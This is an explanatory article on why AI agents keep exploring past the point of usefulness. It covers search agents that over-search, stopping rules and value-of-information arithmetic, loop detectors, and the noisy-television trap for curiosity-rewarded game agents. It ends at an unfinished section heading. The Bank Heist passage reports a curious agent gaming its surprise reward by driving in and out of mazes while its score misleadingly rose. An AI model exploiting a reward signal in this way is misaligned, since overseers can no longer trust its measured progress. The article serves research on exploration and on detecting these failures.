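# Investigation loops in AI agents: why some never stop exploring, and how non-convergence is detected

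## What an investigation loop is and when an investigation has converged

An investigation loop is a run in which an AI agent keeps gathering information after new information has stopped improving its answer or decision. The agent may be an assistant that searches the web, a program that repairs software, or a game player exploring a maze. Each step can look sensible by itself, so the waste is visible only over the whole run.

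*When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (Soudani, Lingg and colleagues, 2026) traces one such run by a deep research agent, a language-model system that answers a question through many rounds of searching and reading. The agent had what it needed to answer by round 8, but it kept sending queries and reading results until it answered at round 23.

An investigation has converged once further work would no longer change the answer enough to matter. That run converged near round 8, while an investigation of a question nobody can answer has converged from the start. The point of convergence is hard to find even in hindsight, because a model can reach a right answer for wrong reasons, or switch between right and wrong answers as new results arrive. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures average correctness over many questions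 against the number of searches. During a live run nobody has the correct answer, so a detector has to rely on indirect signs.

The literature has no single name for the failure. Soudani and colleagues use the term "stagnant reasoning", and Xie and colleagues use "over-searching". In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) use "infinite agentic loops" for a fault in program code where a feedback path has no effective limit. These terms overlap only partly. For example, a run with a strict limit of fifty rounds cannot be an infinite agentic loop, but forty of its rounds may still be useless.

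### The working terms

An agent is a system that chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. In an agent built on a language model, the model proposes each action, such as a search, a command or a click. The program around the model, called the harness, carries out the action and returns the result to the model.

A reward is a number that scores what an agent does, and training makes the agent more likely to take actions that increase it. The score usually depends on the task, such as whether the agent won a game or answered a question correctly. An intrinsic reward is one the agent computes for itself, for instance when it reaches a place it has not visited or meets something it failed to predict. *CaRT* (2025) describes exploration as trying to gain information even through actions that may bring no reward in the short term. Adding an intrinsic reward encourages exploration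 by rewarding those actions immediately, but it can keep rewarding them after they stop helping with the task.

Information gain measures how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs about how its world works. It is usually calculated as the sum of q × log(q/p) over all hypotheses, where p and q are each hypothesis's probability before and after the observation. The result is in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two explanations for a software fault, and a test shifts these to 0.9 and 0.1. The gain is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. If both explanations call for the same repair, this gain does not help with the repair.

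A stopping rule determines whether to end a run based on what it has produced so far. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a rule that ends the search when the estimated usefulness of the results has stayed below a threshold for a set number of searches in a row. A bound is a cruder, fixed limit on steps, time, money or tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), and it ends the run whatever the agent has found. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the typical cap at 20 to 50 steps, and counts an exit as a success only when a check confirms that the agent has reached its goal.

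In ordinary operation, the model's output often determines when a run ends. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), which surveyed how seventeen agent frameworks end a run, quotes the rule in OpenAI's Agents SDK that a run is finished when the model produces text of the desired type and requests no tool. A model that requests another search in every response never meets that condition.

### Repetition, stagnation and endless novelty

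Investigations fail to converge in three ways, and each leaves a different trace.

In repetition, the agent keeps returning to the same action or thought. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast decision model in a simulated household that has to put a cool tomato in a microwave. The model puts a tomato in the microwave without cooling it. It then repeatedly examines the microwave, opens it, finds the tomato and closes the door, and without intervention it continues until the 100-step limit. A program that compares each action and situation with earlier ones can detect this loop within a few rounds.

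The same program would miss stagnation, in which the steps differ but progress has almost stopped. For example, a search agent might ask who designed a certain bridge, then who its architect was, then who engineered it, and get nearly the same five documents each time. No two queries match, but the stagnation shows in the share of retrieved documents that are new, one of the signals Soudani and colleagues compute. If four of the five documents have come up before, that share is 0.2.

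That share doesn't help detect a run in which every observation is new but none teaches the agent anything lasting or relevant. Xie and colleagues illustrate over-searching with the question of who will be president of the United States in 2075. An agent that tries to answer it can read forecasts, profiles of young politicians and essays on demography without ever opening the same page twice. The run would score very well on the novelty of its documents, even though the number of the question's requirements the agent has met would not increase.

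One measure of progress towards the answer could cover every case, but imperfectly. A test for flat progress would eventually flag the microwave run too, but only after the waiting period any such test needs, and it would also flag a hard investigation whose first real evidence arrives late. A narrower test for endless novelty checks whether the latest query has drifted away from the original question. It catches an agent that wanders from presidents to polling methods to the history of statistics, but it does not flag the bridge agent or the microwave agent, because neither ever leaves its subject.

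### The basic stopping calculation

An agent should continue while the value of information, meaning the expected improvement in its decision from one more observation, exceeds the cost of that observation, with both measured in the same unit. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) gives an example in which each document takes £5 of an analyst's working time to read and each relevant document saves £200 in litigation. The analyst should keep reading as long as the next document has more than a 2.5% chance of being relevant.

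Now take a search agent and count a correct answer as worth 1 and a wrong answer as worth 0. Answering now succeeds with probability 0.60. One more search has a 20% chance of finding a document that lifts this to 0.95, and otherwise changes nothing. The prospect after searching is

0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.67

so the search is worth 0.07. At a cost of 0.05, the agent should search. Suppose several useless results then bring the chance of finding the document down to 10%. The search is now worth 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.035, which is less than it costs, and the agent should answer. The switch comes at a chance of one in seven, or about 14%.

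The chance of success falls after each failed search because the failure is evidence that no decisive document exists. Suppose the agent starts with a 60% probability that such a document exists, and a search finds an existing document one time in three. The first search then has a 20% chance of success. After one useless result, the probability that the document exists drops to 50%, and the next search has a 16.7% chance of success and a value of 0.058, which makes it just worth doing. After a second useless result, the probability that the document exists is 40%, the chance of success is 13.3%, and the value of another search is 0.047, so the agent should stop. A third useless result would lower the chance of success to about 10%.

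If an agent keeps its estimate of the next search's chance of success at 20% however many searches fail, it always expects a profit of 0.02 from searching again. After twelve searches it has spent 0.60, as much as its first answer was worth, and it still expects to profit from a thirteenth. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) shows that the cost already spent doesn't affect this choice, because it appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. The agent is in an investigation loop even though it repeats no query and its code has no fault, because it doesn't lower its estimate when searches fail.

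Perfect information could raise the chance of success from 0.60 to 1 at most, so no search can be worth more than 0.40, and the agent should answer immediately if the penalty for searching is 0.40 or more. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) show that under the best possible policy, the expected number of steps is at most the value of perfect information divided by the penalty per step, here 0.40 / 0.05 = 8. A single run can take more steps, because the limit applies to the average.

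### Why looking one step ahead can stop too early

The calculation above assumes the next search is the last. In a variant of the example, the question needs two documents, and neither is useful alone. Each search carries a penalty of 0.05 and has a 60% chance of finding its document. The first search cannot improve the answer by itself, so a one-step rule gives it no value and stops before running it.

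The two searches are worth running when the agent plans them as a pair. The probability of finding both documents is 0.36, so the expected value is 0.36 × 0.35 = 0.126. The expected cost is 0.08, because the agent runs the second search only if the first succeeds. An agent that stops at once therefore gives up an expected net gain of 0.046. *Scores Are Not Decisions* describes the same problem for agents that collect tools. When a task needs a complete set, the one-step value of the next tool depends on the chance that it completes the set, so a relevant tool that leaves the set incomplete has no one-step value.

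Hay and colleagues trace the weakness to the fact that changing one's mind about what to do often takes more than one computation. They also prove that whenever the one-step rule continues, the best policy continues as well, and that if the rule stops now and would stop in every situation that could follow, stopping is correct. The first search example meets that condition, because useless results only lower the chance of success and a found document leaves nothing more to look for. So an agent that looks one step ahead with accurate estimates may stop too soon, but it does not search too long. Long runs past convergence must come from a bad estimate, a reward for searching, or the absence of any such calculation.

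The full calculation works backwards from the end. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) sets it out for an agent that can pay to hand its task over to a helper. At the last permitted step waiting is impossible, so the agent takes the cheaper of handing over and answering. At every earlier step t, with belief b, the lowest expected cost is

V_t(b) = min { cost of handing over now, κ + E[V_{t+1}(b′)] }

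where κ is the price of one more step and b′ is the belief after the next observation. The one-step rule leaves out the option value of continuing, the chance that later evidence will settle the matter cheaply. This value is easy to misread. On average the belief after an observation equals the belief before it, so an agent cannot expect to become more confident by waiting. It gains in the cases where the observation changes what it does.

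A web-searching agent rarely has the probabilities that this backward calculation needs. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes a method that needs less information. If decisions improve steadily with more computation, the true value of continuing lies between the one-step value and the value of perfect information, and the method uses those two limits to train a program that chooses its own computations. Late in the search example, the limits are 0.035 and 0.40. The cost of a search, 0.05, falls between them, so the agent cannot be sure that stopping is right without knowing how later searches depend on this one. Waiting for several poor results in a row is a rough way to guard against stopping too early, but it wastes a few searches in every run that has converged.

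### What the halting problem rules out, and what it leaves

There is no test that correctly predicts, for every agent's program, whether its run will end. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program and input whether the program eventually stops. The usual argument assumes that such a test exists and derives a contradiction. If it existed, one could write a program that applies the test to itself and does the opposite of the prediction. The program would run forever if the prediction were "stops" and stop if it were "runs forever", so the test would be wrong in both cases.

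The halting theorem rules out a test that is right about every program, but tools already in use can determine whether many real programs terminate, and they return "unknown" for the rest. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also do well at predicting whether test programs terminate, trailing only PROTON, the top-ranked verification tool. For an agent, though, whether it stops matters less than whether its steps are useful. A fifty-step cap guarantees that the agent stops, but it doesn't show whether steps 10 to 50 improved the answer.

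Some runs provably never end. *EndWatch* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that a program must repeat itself forever if it returns to exactly the same state at the same point in its code, with nothing random in between. In one of its examples, a counter should leave its loop at 100 but climbs to 50, drops back to 49 and climbs again. When it reaches 50 the second time, the repeated state proves that the loop will never end. A machine with finite memory must eventually stop or revisit a state, but this guarantee is of little practical use, since a memory of a million on-off switches has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states.

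A run's length alone doesn't prove that it will never finish, because it may just be slow, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Engineers use length as a sign anyway. The method in *Automatic Repair of Infinite Loops* (2015) labels a program loop infinite once it passes a million iterations, and that label was wrong once in all of the paper's experiments. The threshold works because ordinary loops seldom come near a million iterations. A fifty-step cap on a research agent has no such margin, and a run that reaches it may have been repeating itself since step 5 or may have been one search away from the answer.

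The exact test also usually misses loops in agents built on language models, because their full state includes a record of everything they have done, which grows with each step. The state at step 40 differs from the state at step 30 even if the agent is opening the same microwave door. Practical detectors compare a reduced description of the state. Yu and colleagues keep selected facts, such as location, inventory and the available actions, and leave out the history and the step number. If the agent has already taken an action twice under the same description, their detector intercepts the third attempt. *CANDID* (2026), built for agents that operate a computer screen, treats nearby click positions as the same click and checks for repeating patterns of two to four actions.

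Deciding what not to count as a loop takes judgement, and any choice will misclassify some cases. Returning to an earlier state can be useful, as when someone lost in a maze goes back to the last junction. *TIDE* (2026) therefore counts a return as a loop only when the agent goes through the same cycle twice in a row. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) requires both the same tool call and the same observation, so a repeated call that returns something new does not count.

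None of these matches is a proof like the one in *EndWatch*, because something outside the description may have changed, and a language model that samples its output at random may take a different path next time. An agent that checks ten times whether a job has finished, and reads "still running" each time, is in a loop by Chen and colleagues' definition, but the eleventh check may return the result it is waiting for.

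## Agents rewarded for surprise and the noisy television

Some reinforcement learning agents, which are trained by trial and error, explore because they are rewarded for surprise. In many games the first reward comes only after hundreds of correct moves, and an agent that starts with random moves may never reach it. Designers therefore also reward the agent for prediction error, the gap between what it expected to observe and what it observed. This intrinsic reward is called curiosity. It works while surprises come from unfamiliar places, but static on a television stays surprising however long the agent watches. An agent that gets more reward in front of the screen than elsewhere tends to stay there, which researchers call the noisy-television problem. No two frames of static match, so a detector that looks for repeated states would never flag the run.

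### How prediction error becomes a reward

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, built a version that revived interest in the idea. Their intrinsic curiosity module computes a reward at each step of a game:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the current picture into a list of 288 numbers called features.
2. The agent chooses an action, such as moving left.
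3. A second network, the forward model, takes the current features and the action and predicts the features of the next picture.
4. The encoder processes the next picture when it arrives, and the agent receives a reward proportional to the squared difference between the predicted and actual features.

In symbols, the reward at step t is

r_t = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

where s_{t+1} is the next picture, φ gives its actual features, φ̂ gives the predicted ones, and η sets the scale. With only two features, a prediction of (0.2, 0.5) and an outcome of (0.6, 0.2), the squared differences are 0.16 and 0.09, and the reward is 0.125 if η is 1.

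Training changes the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to produce larger prediction errors, while the forward model trains on the same observations to reduce those errors. In a game with fixed rules, the reward for a familiar room therefore shrinks, and the agent gets more reward by moving on.

The encoder filters out details in the raw pictures that don't matter to the agent. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. Each leaf's position is very hard to predict, so an agent that had to predict every pixel would keep earning reward for watching a tree. They instead train the encoder on a different problem, using the features of two consecutive pictures to work out which action the agent took between them. The leaves don't help with that, so nothing in the training pushes the encoder to represent them.

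In VizDoom, a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, the agent received a task reward only for reaching a vest. Starting 270 steps away by the best route, a standard learner scored 0%, and the same learner with the curiosity module scored 100%. From 350 steps away, the curious agent got a perfect score in 66% of runs. When the researchers covered 40% of the picture with white noise, the curious agent still got a perfect score from 270 steps away, while a version that predicted pixels struggled. With no task reward, an agent learned to cross more than 30% of the first level of Super Mario Bros. It also learned to dodge and kill enemies, possibly because an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game.

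In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) removed the task reward from 54 environments. An agent using the encoder described above collected more game points than a randomly acting one in 75% of the Atari games. In a larger Mario experiment, an agent with a simpler encoder discovered 11 levels. Seeking surprise can work in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, because the remaining pattern becomes harder to predict as bricks disappear. The agent scores points by breaking more bricks, while losing returns it to a full wall it already knows. The researchers suggest that game designers lay out their games so that novelty and progress coincide. If so, success in games is weak evidence about environments that nobody designed for exploring. In some of the games, the curious agent did worse than a random one.

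### The television in the maze

The television problem did not show up in these games, so Burda and colleagues built an environment to produce it. They started with another maze of nine rooms and gave a task reward of 1 for reaching the room farthest from the start. An agent trained on that reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then placed a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel.

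The television drastically slowed learning, both with the encoder trained to recover actions and with an encoder whose weights were random and fixed. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently when the experiment ran long enough. This 2018 experiment therefore shows a long delay in a maze where the agents also had a task reward to draw them away from the screen, although later papers often describe curious agents as stuck there indefinitely.

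The action-recovering encoder filtered out the white noise in VizDoom but failed in the maze, probably because the agent there could change the screen with a remote control. The VizDoom noise appeared whatever the agent did, so it carried no information about the agent's action. In the maze, a change on the screen is evidence that the agent has just pressed the button. Information about the screen therefore helps the encoder recover actions, and the random pictures can enter the features with it.

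More training of the forward model would not have removed the attraction. Suppose the reward is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what then happened. The average reward for an action is then

average reward = H(next observation) + D(true probabilities ‖ model's probabilities)

H is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next observation is even to someone who knows the true probabilities. The second term, D, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Learning can shrink D to zero but can't change H, so the reward converges to H even with infinite experience (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, *Curiosity in Hindsight*, 2022). A television that picks among eight channels with equal probability keeps giving a reward of log₂ 8 = 3 bits per press, while a corridor that always looks the same gives no reward once the agent has learned it.

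H reflects aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and can't be removed by more data, while D reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. An exploring agent should seek epistemic uncertainty, but it observes only the total error. Burda and colleagues add that the trap doesn't require true randomness, because a poor learning algorithm, a model too simple for its subject, or a hidden part of the environment can also keep prediction error high.

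### Why random network distillation looked immune

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), the agent no longer has to predict what happens next. A network with random, frozen weights turns each observation x into a list of numbers f(x). A second network, f̂, trains on the agent's observations to reproduce those numbers, and the reward is its remaining error:

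r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The numbers are meaningless, but a network tends to make smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training data, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar observation. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the error on one kind of digit fell as the training data included more examples of it.

The paper lists four causes of high prediction error: too few similar examples, randomness in the answer, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best version of the model. Prediction error is a good guide for exploration only when it comes from the first cause. The frozen network always gives the same output for the same input, which removes the randomness from the answer, and the designers can give the second network enough capacity to match it. By this reasoning, a noisy television should not hold the agent's attention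 for long. The method also worked well in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with sparse rewards. Without any task reward, the agent consistently found more than half the rooms. With a task reward, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms in the first level.

The method is weak against static because static makes the input random. Each frame has one correct answer, but the second network has never trained on that frame. A screen of only 100 black or white dots can show 2 to the power of 100 patterns, about 10³⁰, so the agent will not run out of new ones. The network's accuracy on new frames therefore depends on how well it generalises from those it has already seen. Jarrett and colleagues note that if the noise is diffuse enough, the network may never learn the function well, and the agent can still get stuck.

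Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this in several games. In MiniGrid, a simple world of rooms on a grid, they changed one action so that it filled about half of the next observation with random integers and did nothing else. Random network distillation explored well without this action and poorly with it. It also failed in versions of Mario and Space Invaders where an added action replaced the next frame with random photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images.

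The same experiments tested ensembles, which train several forward models and reward the agent where their predictions disagree. On pure noise, all the models should eventually predict the same average, so the disagreement should vanish. The ensembles withstood the random integers in MiniGrid, but they were vulnerable to the photographs, and they did considerably worse still in Mario when the noise was uniformly random pixels. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that both methods fail when the trap contains many novel states.

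They also found a trap that was already part of the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, and the banks move to random positions whenever the car enters or leaves a maze. An agent with the curiosity module explored the maze at first. It then began driving in and out repeatedly while dropping dynamite, because neither the explosions nor the banks' new positions were predictable. An earlier version of the paper, *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (2021), reports that the game score rose as the car crossed fewer distinct maze positions, because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. The score alone would have suggested that exploration was going well, even though it had collapsed.

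### What a coin can teach an agent

The paper on random network distillation gives a coin flip as another example of what can attract an agent rewarded for prediction errors. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction for a fair coin is 0.5. That prediction is wrong by 0.5 whichever side comes up, so the squared error is 0.25 on every flip, no matter how many the agent has seen.

An agent still learning about the coin does slightly worse than that. If it predicts the share of heads in the first n flips, its expected squared error on the next one is 0.25 × (1 + 1/n). This error is 0.275 after 10 flips and 0.25025 after 1,000. Only the excess over 0.25 comes from ignorance, and after 1,000 flips that excess is about a thousandth of the reward.

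Information gain about the coin's bias behaves quite differently. After n flips, the agent's belief about the bias is roughly a bell curve with a width of about 0.5/√n. The gain from the next narrowing of this curve is roughly the logarithm of the old width divided by the new width. The nth flip therefore adds about

½ ln(n/(n − 1)) ≈ 1/(2n) nats

which is 0.05 nats at the 10th flip and 0.0005 at the 1,000th. Over the 990 flips in between, an agent paid for squared error collects about 247 units of reward, while its knowledge of the bias grows by only about 2.3 nats. The same contrast separates ideal agents that seek entropy from ideal agents that seek information.

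The information gain from each flip never reaches zero, so an agent still needs a stopping rule. Suppose each flip carries a penalty of 0.01. An agent rewarded for information gain, measured in nats, should stop at about the 50th flip, while an agent that receives a reward of 0.25 per flip would never stop.

### Subtracting the predicted noise

The aleatoric mapping agents that Mavor-Parker and colleagues propose predict how wrong their own predictions are likely to be. Their network has two outputs, one for the next observation and one for its variance, and the reward is

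r = ‖s_{t+1} − μ̂‖² − η Tr(Σ̂)

where μ̂ is the predicted observation, Tr(Σ̂) is the sum of the predicted variances over all its elements, and η controls how much of that sum to subtract. For a familiar coin with η = 1, the reward is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

The network learns the variance from its own errors. For a single pixel with squared error e² and predicted variance σ², training minimises

e²/σ² + λ ln σ²

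A high predicted variance makes the first term small but the second term large, so the network can't minimize its loss by predicting high variance everywhere. If the average squared error is E, the loss is lowest at σ² = E/λ. The average reward for pure noise is then E × (1 − η/λ), so whether the repair works depends on η and λ. When both are 1, the average reward is zero. When η = 2 and λ = 1, the agent loses reward by watching noise. When η = 2 and λ = 10, 80% of the original reward for noise remains.

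The results in Mario fit this calculation, but those in MiniGrid did not. In Mario, with η = 2 and λ = 1, the farthest distance the agent reached was 616 without the television and 715 with it. With λ = 10, adding the television cut the distance from 1,092 to 451. In MiniGrid, with η and λ both at 1, adding the television cut the number of new states visited from 85 to 5. Lowering λ to 0.1 fixed this, with 100 states visited without the television and 92 with it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues attribute the difference to MiniGrid's sparse observations, which make the network less likely to predict high variance. A designer who doesn't know what noise to expect would have trouble choosing the settings in advance.

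With suitable settings, the television in MiniGrid barely affected the agent, and in Mario and Space Invaders the agent outperformed every other method tested when noise was present. The method needs little extra computation, since it adds one output to a forward model that curiosity already requires. Without the television, the agent explored less well in those two games than random network distillation and the curiosity module, though it nearly matched plain pixel prediction.

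The subtraction also doesn't separate noise from patterns that the forward model is too weak to learn. The 2021 version of the paper divides prediction error into noise, bias (the systematic error of a model that can't represent the truth) and variance that comes from limited data. A curious agent should seek the error that comes from limited data. But the predicted variance, which is subtracted as noise, can absorb any error that persists, including bias, so the agent may abandon a difficult puzzle as well as the noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the separation isn't guaranteed to be exact, and warn that the variance estimates may be unreliable for unfamiliar observations, which an exploring agent often encounters.

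### Explaining the outcome in hindsight

Jarrett and colleagues give the example of a player who bets on 6 when a die is hidden and loses. Nobody could have predicted the loss, but a player who knows the rules can infer afterwards that the die showed a number from 1 to 5, which explains the loss. Someone who doesn't know the rules can't explain it even in hindsight. How well an agent can explain an outcome afterwards is therefore a better measure of its understanding than how well it predicted the outcome.

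Formally, they treat the next state x_{t+1} as a fixed function of the current state, the action and a hidden variable z_{t+1} that contains all the randomness. One network, the generator, looks at the whole transition and produces a value for z. A second network, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the outcome from the state, the action and z. The agent's reward is a weighted sum of the averages of two quantities:

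reconstruction error = ‖x_{t+1} − f(x_t, a_t, z_{t+1})‖²

dependence = log [ p(z_{t+1} | x_t, a_t) / p(z_{t+1}) ]

Without the dependence term, the generator could copy the entire outcome into z. Reconstruction would then be perfect everywhere, and the agent would get no reward for exploring. Training reduces the dependence term, which tends to remove from z anything that the state and action already determine.

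For a coin flip, z can record "heads". The result doesn't depend on the state or the action, and recording it fully explains the outcome, so both terms fall to zero. If the agent opens a door to a room that looks the same on every visit, the room's appearance follows from opening the door, so it doesn't belong in z. The agent then keeps earning reward until the reconstructor has learned what the room looks like.

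Jarrett and colleagues added this reward to BYOL-Explore, an earlier curiosity agent that predicts learned features. They report better exploration in hard Atari games with sticky actions, a standard way of adding randomness in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action. In Montezuma's Revenge, they report state-of-the-art exploration with sticky actions and no loss of performance without them. Sticky actions are a milder test than a television with a remote control because, as Mavor-Parker and colleagues point out, the randomness arises whatever the agent does, so the agent can't trap itself by seeking it out. Jarrett and colleagues also tried several other kinds of randomness in a small grid world.

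Their method needs a generator and an extra training objective on top of the usual prediction model, but they argue that it scales more easily than an ensemble of many models. It also works with any choice of features. Its main difficulty is that the agent must learn what counts as noise while learning how the world works, and mistakes about one affect the other.

### Rewarding learning progress

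Learning progress is the improvement of an agent's predictions over time. Once an agent knows a coin's bias, it can't get any better at predicting the flips, so the coin produces no lasting progress, however large the errors. Mavor-Parker and colleagues trace both the noisy-television problem and the idea of rewarding learning progress to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. One of his 1991 papers used prediction errors directly as rewards. Another that year addressed the resulting problem and proposed rewarding an agent when its errors shrink over time.

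For many years, the difficulty was measuring progress without too much computation. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues wrote that there was no known computationally feasible way to do this, and the paper on random network distillation raised the same problem a year later. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) proposes Learning Progress Monitoring, a method that uses only two networks.

They define the noisy-television problem by splitting the next observation into two parts:

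o′ = g(s′, a) + ε

The first part, g(s′, a), follows from the new state and the action. The second, ε, is noise unrelated to how the environment works. As ε grows, rewards for novelty or prediction error depend more on noise and less on what the agent has yet to learn about g. The definition covers both a screen that is always on and noise that the agent triggers itself.

The first network, the dynamics model, predicts the next observation and updates at regular intervals. Its error is the logarithm of the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual observations. The second network, the error model, trains on a queue of recent errors. Given the current observation and action, it predicts how large an error the dynamics model would have made before its latest update. The reward is the difference between the two:

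r = expected error before the update − actual error after the update

If an update reduces the mean squared error in a new room from 0.20 to 0.10, the reward is ln 0.20 − ln 0.10 = 0.69. If the agent is in front of a screen and the error stays at 0.25, the reward is zero. The agent receives no learning-progress reward until the queue is full, because until then the error model has too little to learn from.

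Hou and colleagues argue against the simpler method of keeping a copy of the old dynamics model and comparing it with the new one on each observation, because a comparison on a single example can come out negative even when the model has gained information. They use the expected error instead, and prove that the reward is then at least the information gain divided by a positive constant, under assumptions that include noise with a bell-shaped distribution. With one further condition, they prove that the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the theorem does not prove this, because a lower bound still allows an observation with less information gain to earn a larger reward.

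Much depends on the assumptions. Suppose the old model predicts heads with probability 0.9 for a fair coin, and an update corrects this to 0.5. The mean squared error improves from 0.41 to 0.25. But the average logarithm of the squared error rises from −2.41 to −1.39, because the old model was almost exactly right whenever heads came up, and the logarithm of a very small error is a large negative number. The average reward is the old value minus the new one, or −1.02, so the agent loses reward for an improvement. Averaging over many pixels before taking the logarithm, as the method does with images, should make this effect much smaller.

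The experiments began with pairs of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, and an image of a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. Learning Progress Monitoring gave similar rewards for both kinds of pair, and both rewards fell to zero after about 150 training steps. The aleatoric mapping agent's rewards took about 400 steps to reach zero and differed between the two kinds of pair before then. A third method, EDT, rewards observations that are far from anything in the agent's memory of the current episode. It gave higher rewards for the random pairs throughout.

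The next test was a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 reachable states, where Learning Progress Monitoring led only in the noisy versions. It covered the most states, 1,434 on average, when the middle room had a wall of random pixels. It also led with 1,340 when the idle action brought up a random photograph. Without noise, EDT led with 1,276, and Learning Progress Monitoring covered about 1,269, calculated from its average of 1,347.6 over the three conditions.

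The researchers also used MountainCar, in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. In the noisy version, one of the agent's controls could freeze the car and return random observations. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each method reached:

| Basis of the reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
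| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| EDT, distance from remembered states | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| EME, a learned distance between successive states | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Aleatoric mapping | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error in action-recovering features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise reduced Learning Progress Monitoring's exploration the least, but four other methods explored more than it did when there was no noise. Its lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is also uncertain, because each method had only five runs and Learning Progress Monitoring's results varied by 14.6 points either way. The aleatoric mapping agent did poorly here but succeeded in the paper that introduced it, where its designers had tuned it for each game.

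In Atari games with and without noise, Learning Progress Monitoring came first in four of six comparisons. With noise, its score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in UpNDown, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME had the best score in Space Invaders without noise, but its score fell to zero when noise was added. In Montezuma's Revenge, Learning Progress Monitoring earned points within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed at least 40 million. In another maze, where stepping into lava is fatal, Learning Progress Monitoring did about as well as the original curiosity module.

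Hou and colleagues estimate that the two networks need about as much computation as an aleatoric mapping agent and much less than an ensemble. They base this on the number of models each method needs and do not give running times.

### Changing noise and learnable distractions

The noise in these experiments came from a fixed probability distribution, such as uniformly random pixels or photographs from one collection. The reward formulas can be used to predict what would happen if the noise changed. If the variance of a screen rises from 0.25 to 1, an aleatoric mapping agent with η = 1 still subtracts 0.25, so it earns 0.75 per frame until its variance prediction catches up. If the noise kept growing, the agent would keep earning reward for watching it. Under Learning Progress Monitoring, the same rise from 0.25 to 1 gives a reward of about −1.39 per frame at first, because the error is larger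 than expected. If the variance instead falls from 1 to 0.25, the agent earns about 1.39 per frame until the error model adjusts, although it has learned nothing. The hindsight method has a similar delay, since its generator has to learn to represent the new noise before the reconstruction error can disappear.

A stream of encrypted data looks like noise but follows a rule that no practical network will find. All three repairs should eventually stop rewarding it, which is the right result. They would also stop rewarding a difficult subject that the agent could master after a long period without improvement. The record of past errors can look identical in both cases, so the agent can't use it to tell them apart.

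An agent can also be distracted by something it can learn. A telephone directory has no pattern for predicting the next number, but the numbers stay the same, so a network can memorise them. Each page then brings learning progress, and an agent rewarded for progress could work through the whole directory instead of doing its task. The directory is irrelevant to the task, but none of these intrinsic rewards measures relevance. Weighting the task reward against the intrinsic reward can limit the distraction, but only once the agent has found some task reward.

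The fixes also change what the agent explores without making it stop. When the intrinsic reward falls to zero, the policy still chooses an action at every step, and the run ends at a set limit, which was 2,100 steps per episode in VizDoom. A designer could stop the agent when its intrinsic reward is low, but would have to use the reward's value before any rescaling. Burda and colleagues, for example, divide the reward in random network distillation by a running estimate of its spread to keep it on a consistent scale, so the rescaled reward is a poor guide to how much the agent is still learning.

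The raw value of the surprise reward can also mislead, because it can be low while much of the environment is still unexplored. Pathak and colleagues took an agent trained on the first level of Mario and continued its training on the third, where the average distance it covered fell from 319 to 97.5. The agent had reached a point it couldn't pass, and everything before that point had become predictable, so it received almost no reward and its policy deteriorated. The researchers compare this to boredom.

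In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward from Learning Progress Monitoring declined as the agent exhausted the areas it could reach. At around 20 million steps, the agent entered a part of the game it had never seen. The reward jumped and guided it towards higher scores. A rule that ended the run whenever learning progress stayed low could have stopped the agent shortly before that discovery.

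## Ideal learners that must keep exploring

The curious game-playing agents learned with neural networks of limited size, so weak learning might explain some of their traps. Theorists rule this out by studying an ideal agent with unlimited computing power that updates its beliefs perfectly. If that agent still never stops exploring, the cause must be its goal or the standard it has to meet.

### An agent that considers every computable world

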